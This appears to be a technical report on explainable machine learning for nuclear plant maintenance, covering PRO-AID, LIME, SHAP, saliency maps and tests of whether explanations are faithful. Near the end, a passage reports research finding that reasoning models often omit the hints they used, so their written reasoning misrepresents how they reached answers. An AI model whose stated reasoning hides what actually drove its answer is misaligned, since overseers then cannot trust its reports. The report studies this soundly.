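Engineers can also start from the physics of the equipment. Argonne National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, does this in PRO-AID, a program that diagnoses faults in plant components and sensors. PRO-AID dates to the 1990s, and Argonne has since worked with INL to modernise its automated reasoning (Menser, 2024, *Staying Ahead of the Curve*).

PRO-AID contains equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. In a healthy system, sensor readings should satisfy each equation, apart from small errors. The difference between the two sides of an equation is its residual. If the residual is clearly not zero, at least one of the sensors or components in that equation is faulty.

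For example, suppose equal flows of the same liquid pass through the two sides of a heat exchanger and no heat escapes. If the hot stream cools by 100 °C, the cold stream should warm by about 100 °C. If the thermometer at the hot stream's outlet reads 10 °C too high, the hot stream appears to cool by only 90 °C, which leaves a residual of 10 °C. This reveals a fault, but any of the four thermometers could be responsible. PRO-AID therefore compares several equations that use different sensors. Where it has no sensor, it can sometimes calculate the missing value from the rest of the system.

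*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes a test of this on an Argonne test loop that purifies liquid sodium, a coolant in some reactor designs. Staff added 10 °C to the reading from one thermocouple (an electrical thermometer) at the hot outlet of a heat exchanger. About a minute later, five residuals had moved away from zero. PRO-AID waits for statistical evidence so that ordinary noise doesn't trigger a diagnosis.

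All five equations used the faulty thermocouple. Each of the exchanger's other three thermocouples was left out of one equation, which used a calculated value instead. If one of those three had been the only faulty sensor, the equation without it should have stayed balanced. An engineer can repeat this elimination on paper, which makes the diagnosis interpretable in a way that a neural network's output is not.

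The team also connected PRO-AID to GPT-4, a large language model, so that operators could ask about a diagnosis in ordinary language. A separate program supplied GPT-4 with the plant's sensors, possible faults and residuals to reduce the risk of invented answers. GPT-4 correctly identified the faulty thermocouple and explained that the other faults would have produced different patterns of residuals.

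GPT-4's comments on the raw data were less convincing. It described a healthy thermocouple's readings as becoming less consistent, then concluded that the sensor was operating normally. The conclusion was right but didn't follow from the reason given. A language model adds a black box to an otherwise readable diagnosis, so operators should be able to see the residuals as well as the text.

A test with one deliberately introduced fault is also limited evidence. Argonne National Laboratory's website describes wider use of PRO-AID, including equipment monitoring with data from two US nuclear utilities, but gives no error rates. Argonne says users need to supply only a diagram of the plant's pipes and instruments, not a list of possible faults. PRO-AID still needs enough sensors to fit its component models, and some of the models' parameters come from training data.

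Developers can also combine physics with an opaque model. Critical heat flux is the point at which vapour coats a heated surface and stops the coolant from removing heat efficiently, which can damage reactor fuel. A hybrid model predicts it with an established formula or table, then uses machine learning to correct the error. *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025) reports relative errors below 6.4 percent for two hybrids, slightly smaller than those of the established formulas. The correction may be opaque, but an engineer can see its size and could limit it.

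### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. A post-hoc explanation is usually a simpler model that imitates the original. It can't match the original everywhere. If it did, the developer could discard the original and use the explanation. If the two models agree 90 percent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user may not know which.

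An explanation can also match a model's outputs while giving the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Similarly, if a network at Salem relied on air temperature, an explanation based on the date might predict its outputs well, because temperature varies with the seasons.

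Another objection is that a black box makes it harder for engineers to account for information the model doesn't have. Suppose a storm has just washed a lot of grass into the river. An engineer using the rule list above can see that it doesn't account for storms, and she can inspect the waterboxes early. With a black box, she may not know whether other readings have already led the model to raise its estimate, so she can't tell how much to add for the storm. When a black box makes a mistake, engineers also have to troubleshoot two models, the original and its explanation.

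Rudin also rejects the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed data set. The team gained much more by interpreting the results and correcting the problems they found in the data. Its most accurate models were sparse, using only a few meaningful inputs.

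That project is closer to plant maintenance than her examples from criminal justice, since it also dealt with ageing equipment and messy records. But she acknowledges that interpretable models take more expertise and computing effort to build. Her claim is also weaker for images, where deep learning has a large advantage and developers can build in only "some forms of interpretability" without losing accuracy. Her argument therefore applies more directly to Salem's pump readings than to ultrasonic inspection images.

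### Whether readable models are less accurate

Several comparisons have found that readable models perform slightly worse than opaque ones. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Out of 1,000 such pairs, the black box would put 83 in the wrong order and the additive model 100, about a fifth more.

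According to the same work, a black box with explanations can be a good combination. Its method builds a new predictor from the explanations and measures how much accuracy it loses. At the correlations typical of tabular data, the loss was 1 to 2 percent of R², the share of variation in an outcome that a model accounts for. The loss came from dependence between inputs, so the result may be less reassuring for a nuclear plant, where many sensors respond to the same physical changes.

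*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews evidence for and against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In one comparison, on 16 bio-pharmaceutical classification tasks, opaque combinations of models were more accurate than decision trees and decision lists, but only by a limited amount. In another, on public policy problems, researchers found no direct trade-off and did not find that interpretable models were inherently easier to explain. A decision tree with hundreds of branches can be as hard for an engineer to use as a neural network.

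Noise in the data may affect how much less accurate a simple model is than a complex one. When data are noisy, many different models often fit about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes a correlation between this effect and the existence of simple, accurate models. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains why: if good models make up a large enough share of the possible models, at least one of them is probably simple. The effect may be weaker when there is little noise.

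Salem's fouling data are probably noisy, because the researchers estimated the dates of faults from work orders and logs. A physics simulation gives the same answer for the same inputs every time, so simplifying a model that imitates one could reduce accuracy more than simplifying a model trained on the Salem data.

A developer also cannot assume that any particular interpretable method will work best. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 such methods on 216 data sets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. Symbolic regression and explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model, were usually best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into classes, such as healthy and fouled. Methods that explicitly search for a small model took much longer to train, but this matters little for a model that a plant might use for years.

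In its later work on Salem, the INL team directly compared six kinds of model on nuclear plant data. Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, used 220,702 records, about a fifth of which showed fouling. They trained each kind of model on five of the plant's six groups of pumps and tested it on the group left out, repeating this for each group. They also varied how many healthy records they kept for each fouled one. The table shows the median recall, normally the share of real fouling that a model detects.

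| Model | 1 healthy per fouled | 2 healthy per fouled | 3 healthy per fouled | 5 healthy per fouled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Linear classifier | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Gaussian Bayes | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Neural network | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

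With equal numbers of healthy and fouled records, the decision tree did as well as the neural network. Making the network larger didn't noticeably improve its results. But with five healthy records for each fouled one, the tree's median score fell to zero, meaning it tended to label everything healthy. The neural network and XGBoost, which combines many trees, did much better.

Some decision trees might still handle unbalanced data despite the median of zero. The researchers tried many settings for each model, so the median probably includes poor settings as well as good ones. Some of their settings also appear to have stopped trees from splitting small groups of records further, which would make rare faults harder to separate. A developer could choose better settings or, as the team did, discard some healthy records before training.

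The table also reports recall without precision, the share of fouling alarms that are correct. A model that always reported fouling would have a recall of 1.00 but would be useless. Walker and colleagues' written definition of recall is closer to that of precision. A licensee would need both figures before choosing the tree, because frequent false alarms could send staff to clean healthy waterboxes.

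### How LIME explains a single output

If developers choose a black box, they can use a post-hoc method such as LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME approximates the black box near one set of readings, and it works with any model whose inputs and outputs the developer has access to. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) sets out the procedure, which for a fouling alarm would be:

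1. Take the readings that produced the alarm and make many slightly altered copies.
2. Run each copy through the black box and record its score.
3. Give more weight to the copies closest to the original readings.
4. Fit a simple model, often a straight-line equation with few inputs, to the weighted scores.

The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. If the temperature coefficient is large and positive, a slightly higher temperature difference would have raised the score. The algorithm chooses the simple model g that minimizes:

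L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g imitates the black box f near the original readings x, with πₓ giving the weights. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, such as the number of inputs in the equation. The weight of a copy at distance D is often exp(−D²/σ²), where the developer chooses the width σ. If σ is 1, a copy at distance 1 gets a weight of 0.37 and a copy at distance 2 gets 0.02.

The width of the neighbourhood can change the explanation, because a wide one can blur together regions where the model behaves differently and a narrow one may pick up noise. Changing readings independently can also create combinations that would never occur in the plant, such as a motor drawing far more current without warming up. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) adds that LIME's contributions don't sum to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, which makes it hard to check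 that nothing is missing.

### How Shapley values share out a score

Shapley values do have that property. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Here, the members are the model's inputs and the winnings are the difference between the model's score and a baseline. The Shapley value of input j is:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

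The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out j. There are n inputs, |S| is the number in the set, and v(S) is the model's score when it has only the inputs in S. The second bracket is how much adding j to S changes that score. The first bracket weights the sets so that the sum is j's average contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added.

Suppose a model scores condenser fouling from the temperature difference and the pump current. Its baseline score, with neither reading, is 0.10. It gives 0.40 with the temperature alone, 0.20 with the current alone and 0.80 with both. There are two possible orders:

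| Order of arrival | Added by temperature | Added by current |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, then current | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
| Current, then temperature | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Temperature gets 0.45 and current gets 0.25. Adding these to the baseline of 0.10 gives the full score of 0.80.

The averages hide part of what the model does. On their own, the readings add 0.30 and 0.10, bringing the score to only 0.50. The remaining 0.30 appears only when the model has both, and the Shapley method splits it equally between them. An engineer who sees 0.45 and 0.25 can't tell that the combination matters so much, though she would see it immediately in a rule requiring both readings to be high.

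A trained model normally requires a value for every input, so calculating a score from "temperature alone" still means supplying a value for the current. One common method fills in the current from reference records and averages the resulting scores. The explanation then depends on those records. If they all come from summer, the method may attribute more of the score to a winter temperature because it differs more from the reference temperatures.

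Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical because the number of possible sets doubles with each input, from 32 for five inputs to more than a trillion for 40. A widely used method called SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) estimates the values instead.

SHAP can help where fixed rules are difficult to write. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) describes a system for detecting false sensor data at PUR-1, Purdue University's research reactor. The SHAP values, which measure each signal's contribution to the detection model's error, were distinctively negative for falsified signals and close to zero for genuine ones. The researchers also tried rules based on correlations between signals, which could distinguish the data sets but required knowledge of the exceptions. Some relationships varied too much to express as rules.

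### Gradients and heat maps

Neural networks allow another kind of explanation because software can calculate the gradient of the output with respect to each input, which is how fast the output changes as that input changes. For an ultrasonic image of a weld, this gives one number per pixel. A program can display these numbers as a heat map, also called a saliency map, with the brightest colours on the pixels where a small change would affect the crack score most.

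Gradients are quick to compute but describe only the effect of small changes in the input. Suppose a network's fouling score rises with the temperature difference and levels off at 0.99 above 20 °F. At 25 °F, the gradient is almost zero, even though the large temperature difference is the reason for the high score. Some methods deal with this by adding up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one, but the result depends on the reference chosen.

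Rudin objects that a heat map shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same on a photograph of a dog. An inspector checking a weld could have the same problem, because a bright patch over an ultrasonic echo could mean either that the network had correctly detected a crack or that it had misclassified the shape of the weld as one. The inspector would learn more from comparing the maps for "crack" and "no crack" than from seeing only the map for the network's answer.

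### What the explanations showed at Salem

INL's earlier work on Salem used SHAP and LIME to examine three black-box models. Agarwal and colleagues had hourly plant records from 2009 to January 2021, although motor current was available only from late 2017. They removed outliers and duplicate timestamps and filled gaps with moving averages. The models used five inputs: the temperature difference, the motor current, and the temperatures of the motor's stator winding, inboard bearing, and outboard bearing. Inlet pressure is another important symptom, but staff measured it by hand too rarely to include it.

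XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The team trained the model on 13,768 records and tested it on 1,566 records from a pump excluded from the training data. The model was 91.4 percent accurate on the training data and 89.3 percent accurate on the test pump.

The other two models were a random forest, which combines trees trained on different random samples, and a four-layer neural network. The team divided the records into four periods, tested on each in turn and repeated the process ten times. The average test accuracies were:

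| Inputs | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 83.8% | 82.6% |
| Temperature difference and motor current | 80.1% | 80.5% |
| Those two and outboard-bearing temperature | 85.5% | 83.0% |
| All except temperature difference | 83.4% | 80.2% |

Most of the standard deviations were between 3 and 4 percentage points, so the small differences in the table may not mean much. XGBoost's higher figure came from a different test, so it doesn't show that XGBoost was the best model.

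SHAP and LIME both ranked the temperature difference as the most important input by a wide margin. For the random forest, its SHAP importance was 0.219, compared with 0.079 for the next input, the outboard-bearing temperature. LIME gave the temperature difference 0.276 and ranked motor current second at 0.122. The two methods calculate importance differently, so their disagreement about second place doesn't show that either is wrong, but it does mean the ranking isn't a fixed property of the model.

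An input can have a high importance score without being necessary to the model. Removing the temperature difference reduced the random forest's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The other readings probably contain some of the same information, and a retrained model can use them instead.

Engineers could compare the explanations with what they know about fouling. A higher temperature difference pushed XGBoost's score towards fouling, as the physics predicts. Motor current contributed little, although plant engineers consider it one of the main symptoms. The researchers attributed this to inconsistency in the current, which sometimes rises with fouling, sometimes falls, and also varies with the river's temperature.

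The most useful finding was that the random forest may have been using the outboard bearing's temperature as a proxy for the season. In one case, it predicted fouling with 82 percent confidence, and LIME showed that a low bearing temperature had contributed to the result. Fouling doesn't obviously cool a bearing, but bearing temperature follows the weather, and more fouling occurs in winter. The accuracy figures alone wouldn't have revealed this possibility, since adding the bearing temperature to the two main symptoms improved both models' test scores.

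Using the season may be reasonable because it does affect the chance of fouling, but it could make the model too slow to report fouling in warm weather. One of the researchers' cases began on 23 July 2018. The shortcut might also fail at PSEG's other plant in the study, which takes its cooling water from a cooling-tower basin instead of directly from the river. The researchers suggested adding the outside air temperature as an input to test the idea. Their 2023 models included the week of the year, so the season is at least an explicit input.

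The team also examined what happens when a sensor fails. For one fouled record from February 2018, XGBoost's fouling probability fell from 0.94 to 0.68 without the temperature difference and to 0.82 without the motor current. An engineer could use results like these to decide which sensors the plant must repair before relying on the model again. A reviewer would still question the numbers, because the report gives the model's raw output for the complete record as 1.80, which the usual conversion turns into a probability of 0.86, not 0.94.

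In a separate test, the team retrained XGBoost without certain inputs and measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The team concluded that removing the temperature difference lowered performance the most. This was true on the training data, where the score fell to 0.83. On the test pump, however, the model scored 0.88 without the temperature difference and 0.82 without the outboard-bearing temperature. The outboard-bearing temperature, though apparently seasonal, may therefore have mattered more on a new pump than the report's conclusion implies, but one pump is too little evidence to be sure.

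### What favours each choice

A black box can be reasonable for a low-consequence use such as fouling detection. If the model misses a fouled waterbox, the plant usually loses output, and if it raises an alarm, staff can check the temperature and current before sending anyone to clean the waterbox. Even a small gain in accuracy may pay for itself when a single cleaning can recover 30 megawatts. Explanations help developers find shortcuts like the seasonal one, and an occasional misleading explanation does limited harm.

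Interpretable models have advantages here too. A plant engineer can correct a bad limit without a machine-learning specialist, and the decision tree's results suggest that a licensee might lose very little accuracy by choosing an interpretable model. Errors can still have consequences in this low-consequence application. At Salem, losing more than half of the circulating pumps forces the unit to shut down, so a model that misses several faults at once could contribute to a reactor trip.

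The case for interpretable models gets stronger as the consequences of an error increase. If a short rule list recommends maintenance on an emergency cooling pump, an assessor can examine it much as she would conventional software. She can test values around each limit, look for combinations the rules don't cover and ask the licensee to give a physical reason for each limit. With a black box, she has to assess the model, the explanation method and the evidence that the explanation is faithful, meaning it reflects what the model computes.

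The best argument for using a black box in a high-consequence setting is that it prevents harm a readable model would not. If a neural network finds dangerous cracks that inspectors and simpler models miss, refusing to use it also carries a risk. The licensee might keep the existing inspection and use the network only to flag additional areas. This limits the damage from a wrong output without requiring anyone to understand the network completely. The argument is much weaker for tabular sensor data, where a black box is often only slightly more accurate than a readable model.

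Rudin proposes two policies for high-stakes decisions that could help regulators choose between readable and opaque models. The stricter one would ban a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. A regulator could adopt the weaker policy without deciding in advance how much accuracy to give up for readability. To comply, a licensee would have to build a serious interpretable alternative, test both models on the same data, including rare faults, and report both false alarms and missed faults.

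## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A licensee that uses a black box has to show that the explanations of its output are faithful to the model. Faithfulness is hard to judge by reading the explanations. An engineer will probably accept an explanation of a fouling alarm at Salem that names the temperature difference, because fouling does raise it, but the model may have responded to something else, such as the season. A method that always named the temperature difference, without examining the model, would look just as convincing.

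An odd explanation can also be faithful. LIME's result that a cool bearing pointed towards fouling made little physical sense, but it may have described the random forest correctly. An engineer who dismissed it as implausible would have missed a possible flaw in the model.

A test of faithfulness has to compare the explanation with the model, so asking users for their opinion is not enough. Walker and colleagues showed a simplified version of their fouling display to 32 people, who responded positively overall. Their response is evidence that people accept the explanations, but they might have liked unfaithful ones just as much.

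### Removing the inputs said to matter

The most common test is to replace the inputs that an explanation ranks highly and check whether the model's output changes. Suppose a fouling score starts at 0.10, a high temperature difference adds 0.45, and a high pump current adds 0.25, for a total of 0.80. This score is additive, so each reading contributes the same amount regardless of the other.

If the explanation ranks temperature first, a tester replaces the temperature with a normal value, and the score falls to 0.35. She then replaces the current as well, and it falls to 0.10. Next she repeats the test in the opposite order, which gives 0.55 and then 0.10. The degradation score is the average gap between the two sequences:

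[(0.55 − 0.35) + (0.10 − 0.10)] / 2 = 0.10

A positive result means the inputs ranked high affect the output more than those ranked low. If the explanation had ranked current first, the result would have been −0.10.

The replacement value matters because, as with LIME, the altered readings can be unrealistic. If the tester sets coolant pressure to zero in a record from a reactor at full power, the output may change because the combination is absurd, even if pressure had little effect on the original output. Normal readings from the same power level are safer replacements.

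Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, checked the removal test against cases with a known answer. They generated series of 150 readings and hid a pattern, such as a pulse or a gradual rise, in part of each one. They trained two kinds of neural network to tell two classes apart by the pattern's size or length. They then applied three explanation methods and scored them both by the removal test and by how well the highlighted readings matched the pattern's location. The two scores were only weakly correlated and often contradicted each other.

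This may be because a network doesn't need the whole pattern. If the first few readings of a pulse are enough, a faithful explanation will highlight only those, so it will do well on the removal test but badly on the comparison with the full pattern.

*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer et al., 2025) found that removal scores can also differ between the classes a model predicts. An average over all records could therefore hide poor explanations of one class. For a fouling model, the licensee should report scores for alarms and healthy results separately, especially since alarms are much rarer.

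Some researchers retrain the model on the highly ranked inputs instead of replacing the others. Chae, Kim and Koo did this at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute for *Comparative Analysis of XAI Methods for Critical Parameter Identification and Feature Compression* (2024). Using an IAEA simulator of a small pressurized-water reactor, they trained a network to recognise 35 abnormal and emergency scenarios from 116 measurements. With each of seven explanation methods, they then selected 20 measurements and trained a new network on them. The networks trained on the selections from saliency maps and from DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, reached peak accuracies above 90 percent.

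This is useful to a designer who wants a smaller model, but it doesn't test faithfulness. The new network may use the 20 measurements in ways the original never did. It could also perform well using measurements the original ignored, since a retrained network can learn to use other measurements in place of a missing input, as apparently happened with the temperature difference at Salem.

### Randomising the weights

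*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) notes that heat maps can look coherent while being unrelated to the model's decision. Even an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, will outline a weld and any crack in an ultrasonic image without using the neural network.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test for this. The tester replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and produces the map again. The random network has learned nothing about cracks, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what the trained network learned. A linear model makes the idea clear:

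f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The gradient explanation is the pair of weights, so it must change when random values replace them, for example when 3 and 1 become 0.2 and −2. In a deep network, the tester can randomise each layer separately, or start near the output and randomise the layers cumulatively. A related test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that "crack" and "no crack" no longer correspond to what the images show.

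Some popular methods failed the test. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, did not depend on the model's parameters or its training data. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when researchers built images containing two objects and trained networks to respond to only one of them. A licensee should therefore run the test on its own model and inspection images.

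Passing the test is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. A map that changes with the model's weights depends on them in some way, but it could still highlight the wrong part of the weld. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* therefore goes further than the test can support when it takes passing as a sign that its maps show which parts of an image the model uses.

### Repeating the explanation under sensor noise

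Sensor readings fluctuate slightly even when the plant is steady. An explanation is of little use to an engineer if the main reason it gives for an alarm switches between temperature and current with each small fluctuation.

*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which deals with energy systems, measures this by adding a little noise to each input x and recalculating the SHAP values ψ:

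stability = 1 − average ‖ψ(x) − ψ(x′)‖ / average ‖ψ(x)‖

Here x′ is the noisy copy, and the double bars mean the length of the vector of values. Suppose noise changes the value for temperature from 0.45 to 0.40 and the value for current from 0.25 to 0.31. The change has a length of 0.078 and the original vector has a length of 0.515, so stability for this record is about 0.85. The fault-detection models in that work had stable explanations, but a neural network for predicting energy was highly sensitive to small changes.

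In a stability test, the noise added to each sensor's readings should match that sensor's documented accuracy, and the tester should record how much both the explanation and the model's output change. If the output changes sharply, an unstable explanation may be faithful to an unstable model. A stable explanation can also be unfaithful, because a method that always gave the same explanation would have a perfect stability of 1.

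The same framework has a measure called fidelity, which sounds like faithfulness but is narrower. It checks whether the baseline and the SHAP values add up to the model's output:

fidelity = 1 − (mean squared error of the sum) / (variance of the output)

If an explanation swapped the two contributions, giving temperature 0.25 and current 0.45, the sum would still be 0.80 and fidelity would still be perfect. A licensee that reports "100 percent fidelity" on this measure has shown only that the explanation's numbers add up to the right total.

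### Comparing methods and checking against a simulator

*Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP with integrated gradients, a path-based gradient method. The comparison used the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant in which engineers can introduce faults. The plant's reactor is a chemical vessel, but its pumps, valves and control loops are much like those in a nuclear plant.

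When the temperature of the reactor's cooling water was disturbed, SHAP and integrated gradients both identified the reactor temperature, the temperature of the cooling water leaving the reactor, and the cooling-water valve. When the composition of a feed stream changed, SHAP identified the compressor's work and the temperature of the cooling water leaving the separator, while integrated gradients identified the reactor's cooling-water temperature and valve. The neural network recognised both faults with 99 percent accuracy, so its accuracy did not indicate whether the explanations would agree.

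The researchers thought SHAP might be more informative because the variables it named had departed further from normal. That is a judgement about the plant, and it doesn't show which variables the network used. All four had changed considerably, and the network could have used any of them. Agreement between methods is not conclusive either, since SHAP and integrated gradients both compare readings with a reference, and a badly chosen reference could distort both explanations. Methods can also differ widely on reactor data. When Chae and colleagues compared eight methods, even the measurement selected most often appeared on only five of the eight lists.

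A simulator can help test explanations because its users know which fault they introduced. But the model may detect that fault from one of its effects. For example, when cooling water arrives too warm, the control system opens the cooling-water valve further to keep the reactor at the right temperature. The valve's position may then be the clearest symptom, even though the valve is working properly. If the model relies on that position, a faithful explanation will name it, and a tester who expects the explanation to name the water temperature will wrongly mark the explanation as a failure.

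A stricter test puts the answer in only one signal. A licensee could add a small artificial disturbance to one simulated sensor, leave every other reading unchanged and train a test model to detect it. If the model succeeds, it must be using that sensor, and the explanation should name it. The licensee could also apply the explanation method to a short rule list, because anyone can see which inputs the rules use. Passing both tests would not prove that the method works on the larger model in the plant, but failing such easy cases would be a good reason to reject it.

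Shin, Bae and Lee (2025) use simulator data to train a second model on the patterns of explanations that accompany each type of event, then flag a diagnosis if its explanation doesn't fit the usual pattern. This could warn operators of a wrong diagnosis. But the check only tests consistency, and an explanation method could misdescribe the model in the same way every time.

### Correlated and redundant sensors

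Nuclear plants deliberately measure important quantities through several channels, so methods that rank inputs can understate how much those quantities matter. In the additive score above, temperature was worth 0.45 and pump current 0.25. If the model instead reads the same temperature through two equally weighted channels, each is worth 0.225 and current moves to the top of the ranking, although the model responds to the plant as before. With four channels, each would be worth about 0.11.

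Grouping the two temperature channels fixes this, because their combined value of 0.45 puts temperature first again. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) describes the same problem on a larger scale, where a display of only the ten most important inputs can leave out a large group of correlated ones entirely. It suggests clustering inputs by the strength of their correlation, whether positive or negative.

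*groupShapley* (2021) treats each group of inputs as a single input when calculating Shapley values. For an additive score, the result equals the sum of the individual values, but the two can differ when inputs interact. In the earlier Shapley example, temperature and current reinforced each other and received 0.45 and 0.25. If that model took temperature from two identical channels and used the higher reading, each channel would receive 0.20. Adding them gives 0.40, while treating them as one group gives the original 0.45.

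Grouping hides how the model uses each channel. If a network takes nearly all its information from one of two thermometers, a fault in that thermometer could mislead it even while the other still works. The licensee should report the value of the group and also test what happens when each channel fails individually. The removal test needs the same care, because replacing one channel may barely change the output, and it creates a disagreement between channels that the model would normally see only when a sensor is faulty.

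Correlated inputs can cause difficulty even if they aren't duplicates. For example, a pump's current, winding temperature and bearing temperature tend to change together. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) explains that fixing one correlated input changes the likely values of the others, which alters how SHAP divides credit for a prediction. Depending on how SHAP fills in missing readings, it can even give credit to an input that the model ignores.

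When two sensors carry almost the same information, retraining may replace a model that relies mainly on sensor A with an equally accurate one that relies mainly on sensor B. Independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in a preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility*, that no ranking of the sensors by importance can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking has to put first the sensor each model relies on more, a stable ranking has to be the same for both models, and a complete ranking has to place one sensor above the other.

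A software check of the proof confirms its logic, but not how closely a particular plant's data fit the assumptions. The paper's survey of 77 public data sets found unstable rankings in 68 percent of them. For models such as XGBoost, the paper's basic formula for how much the dominant sensor is overweighted is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two sensors. The factor is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99. A correction based on the paper's experiments reduces this factor.

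Caraker and colleagues suggest training at least five models with different random seeds and checking whether the difference in importance between two inputs is large compared with how much that difference varies across models. If it isn't, the licensee should report a tie. Averaging the explanations of 25 or more models makes the ranking much more stable. But if the plant installs only one of those models, the average may not describe it, and a regulator would still need to know which sensor the installed model depends on.

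### Looking inside a language model

Some researchers test an explanation by changing a model's internals instead of its inputs. Lee (2025) tried this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, using a small Google language model, Gemma-3-1b-it. Lee adapted the model to questions about boiling-water reactors with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

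GPT-4o generated 1,304 question-and-answer pairs from technical documents. Lee used 80 percent of them for training and kept the rest, about 260, for evaluation. He compared the average activation, or output, of each neuron in the final layer of its kind before and after the adaptation. He selected the six neurons that had changed most, of which five had become more active and one less active. To silence a neuron, he set its output to zero while the model answered the evaluation questions.

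The adaptation raised the model's average BLEU score from 0.027 to 0.150. BLEU measures how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Silencing all six neurons lowered the score to 0.139. This drop was statistically significant, as were the smaller drops from silencing either of the two neurons whose activity had increased most. Silencing one of the others alone raised the score to 0.152.

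Some answers also became less detailed. The adapted model described the high-pressure coolant injection system as supplying water automatically after a small leak if the reactor stays at high pressure. With the six neurons silenced, the model described the system only as maintaining the water level in the reactor vessel.

Lee presents the method as a pathway to "nuclear-grade" assurance that could help with the verification the NRC requires, but the results support a much more modest claim. Silencing the six neurons removed 0.011 of the 0.123 gain in score from adaptation, so about 91 percent of the gain did not depend on them. Lee does not report silencing six other neurons for comparison, which might have lowered the score just as much. He also chose the neurons using the same questions he then tested them on.

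BLEU doesn't check facts, as Lee acknowledges, and here it gives higher scores to answers worded like GPT-4o's. Changing one word can make an answer dangerous but barely affect its score. Lee also assigns roles such as "procedural logic" to individual neurons based on a few changed answers. Intervening inside a model is a stronger test than inspecting a heat map because it can show that a part has an effect. But an assessor could not use these results to trace a safety requirement to the computation that meets it.

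Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but recent research gives little reason to treat this text as a faithful explanation. A common test adds a hint to a question and checks whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they used less than 20 percent of the time. Other tests cut the reasoning short or insert mistakes to see whether the answer changes, and *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that the results depend on the model and the task. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), the text tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but models may also keep writing long after they have reached one. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that harder problems and training for reasoning strengthen the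 link between text and answer, while larger models without that training often answer without relying on the reasoning they write. Researchers have begun to compare the text with a model's internal states, as in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026). For now, an engineer can check the facts in the text against plant records but shouldn't assume that it shows how the model reached its answer.

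### What a reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer should start by asking which claim in the safety case the explanation supports, and what would happen if the explanation were wrong. If the licensee would make the same claim without it, detailed testing may not be worth the effort. Otherwise, the reviewer should ask for:

- explanations of the exact model version the plant will run, with the method's settings and reference data
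- a list of redundant and correlated inputs, how the licensee grouped them, and what happens when each channel fails
- removal tests on realistic replacement values, with separate results for each type of output and a comparison with randomly ranked inputs
- the results of randomising the weights, particularly for heat maps
- the change in both explanation and output under each sensor's documented noise
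- simulator cases in which only one signal contained the answer, including those where the explanation failed to name it

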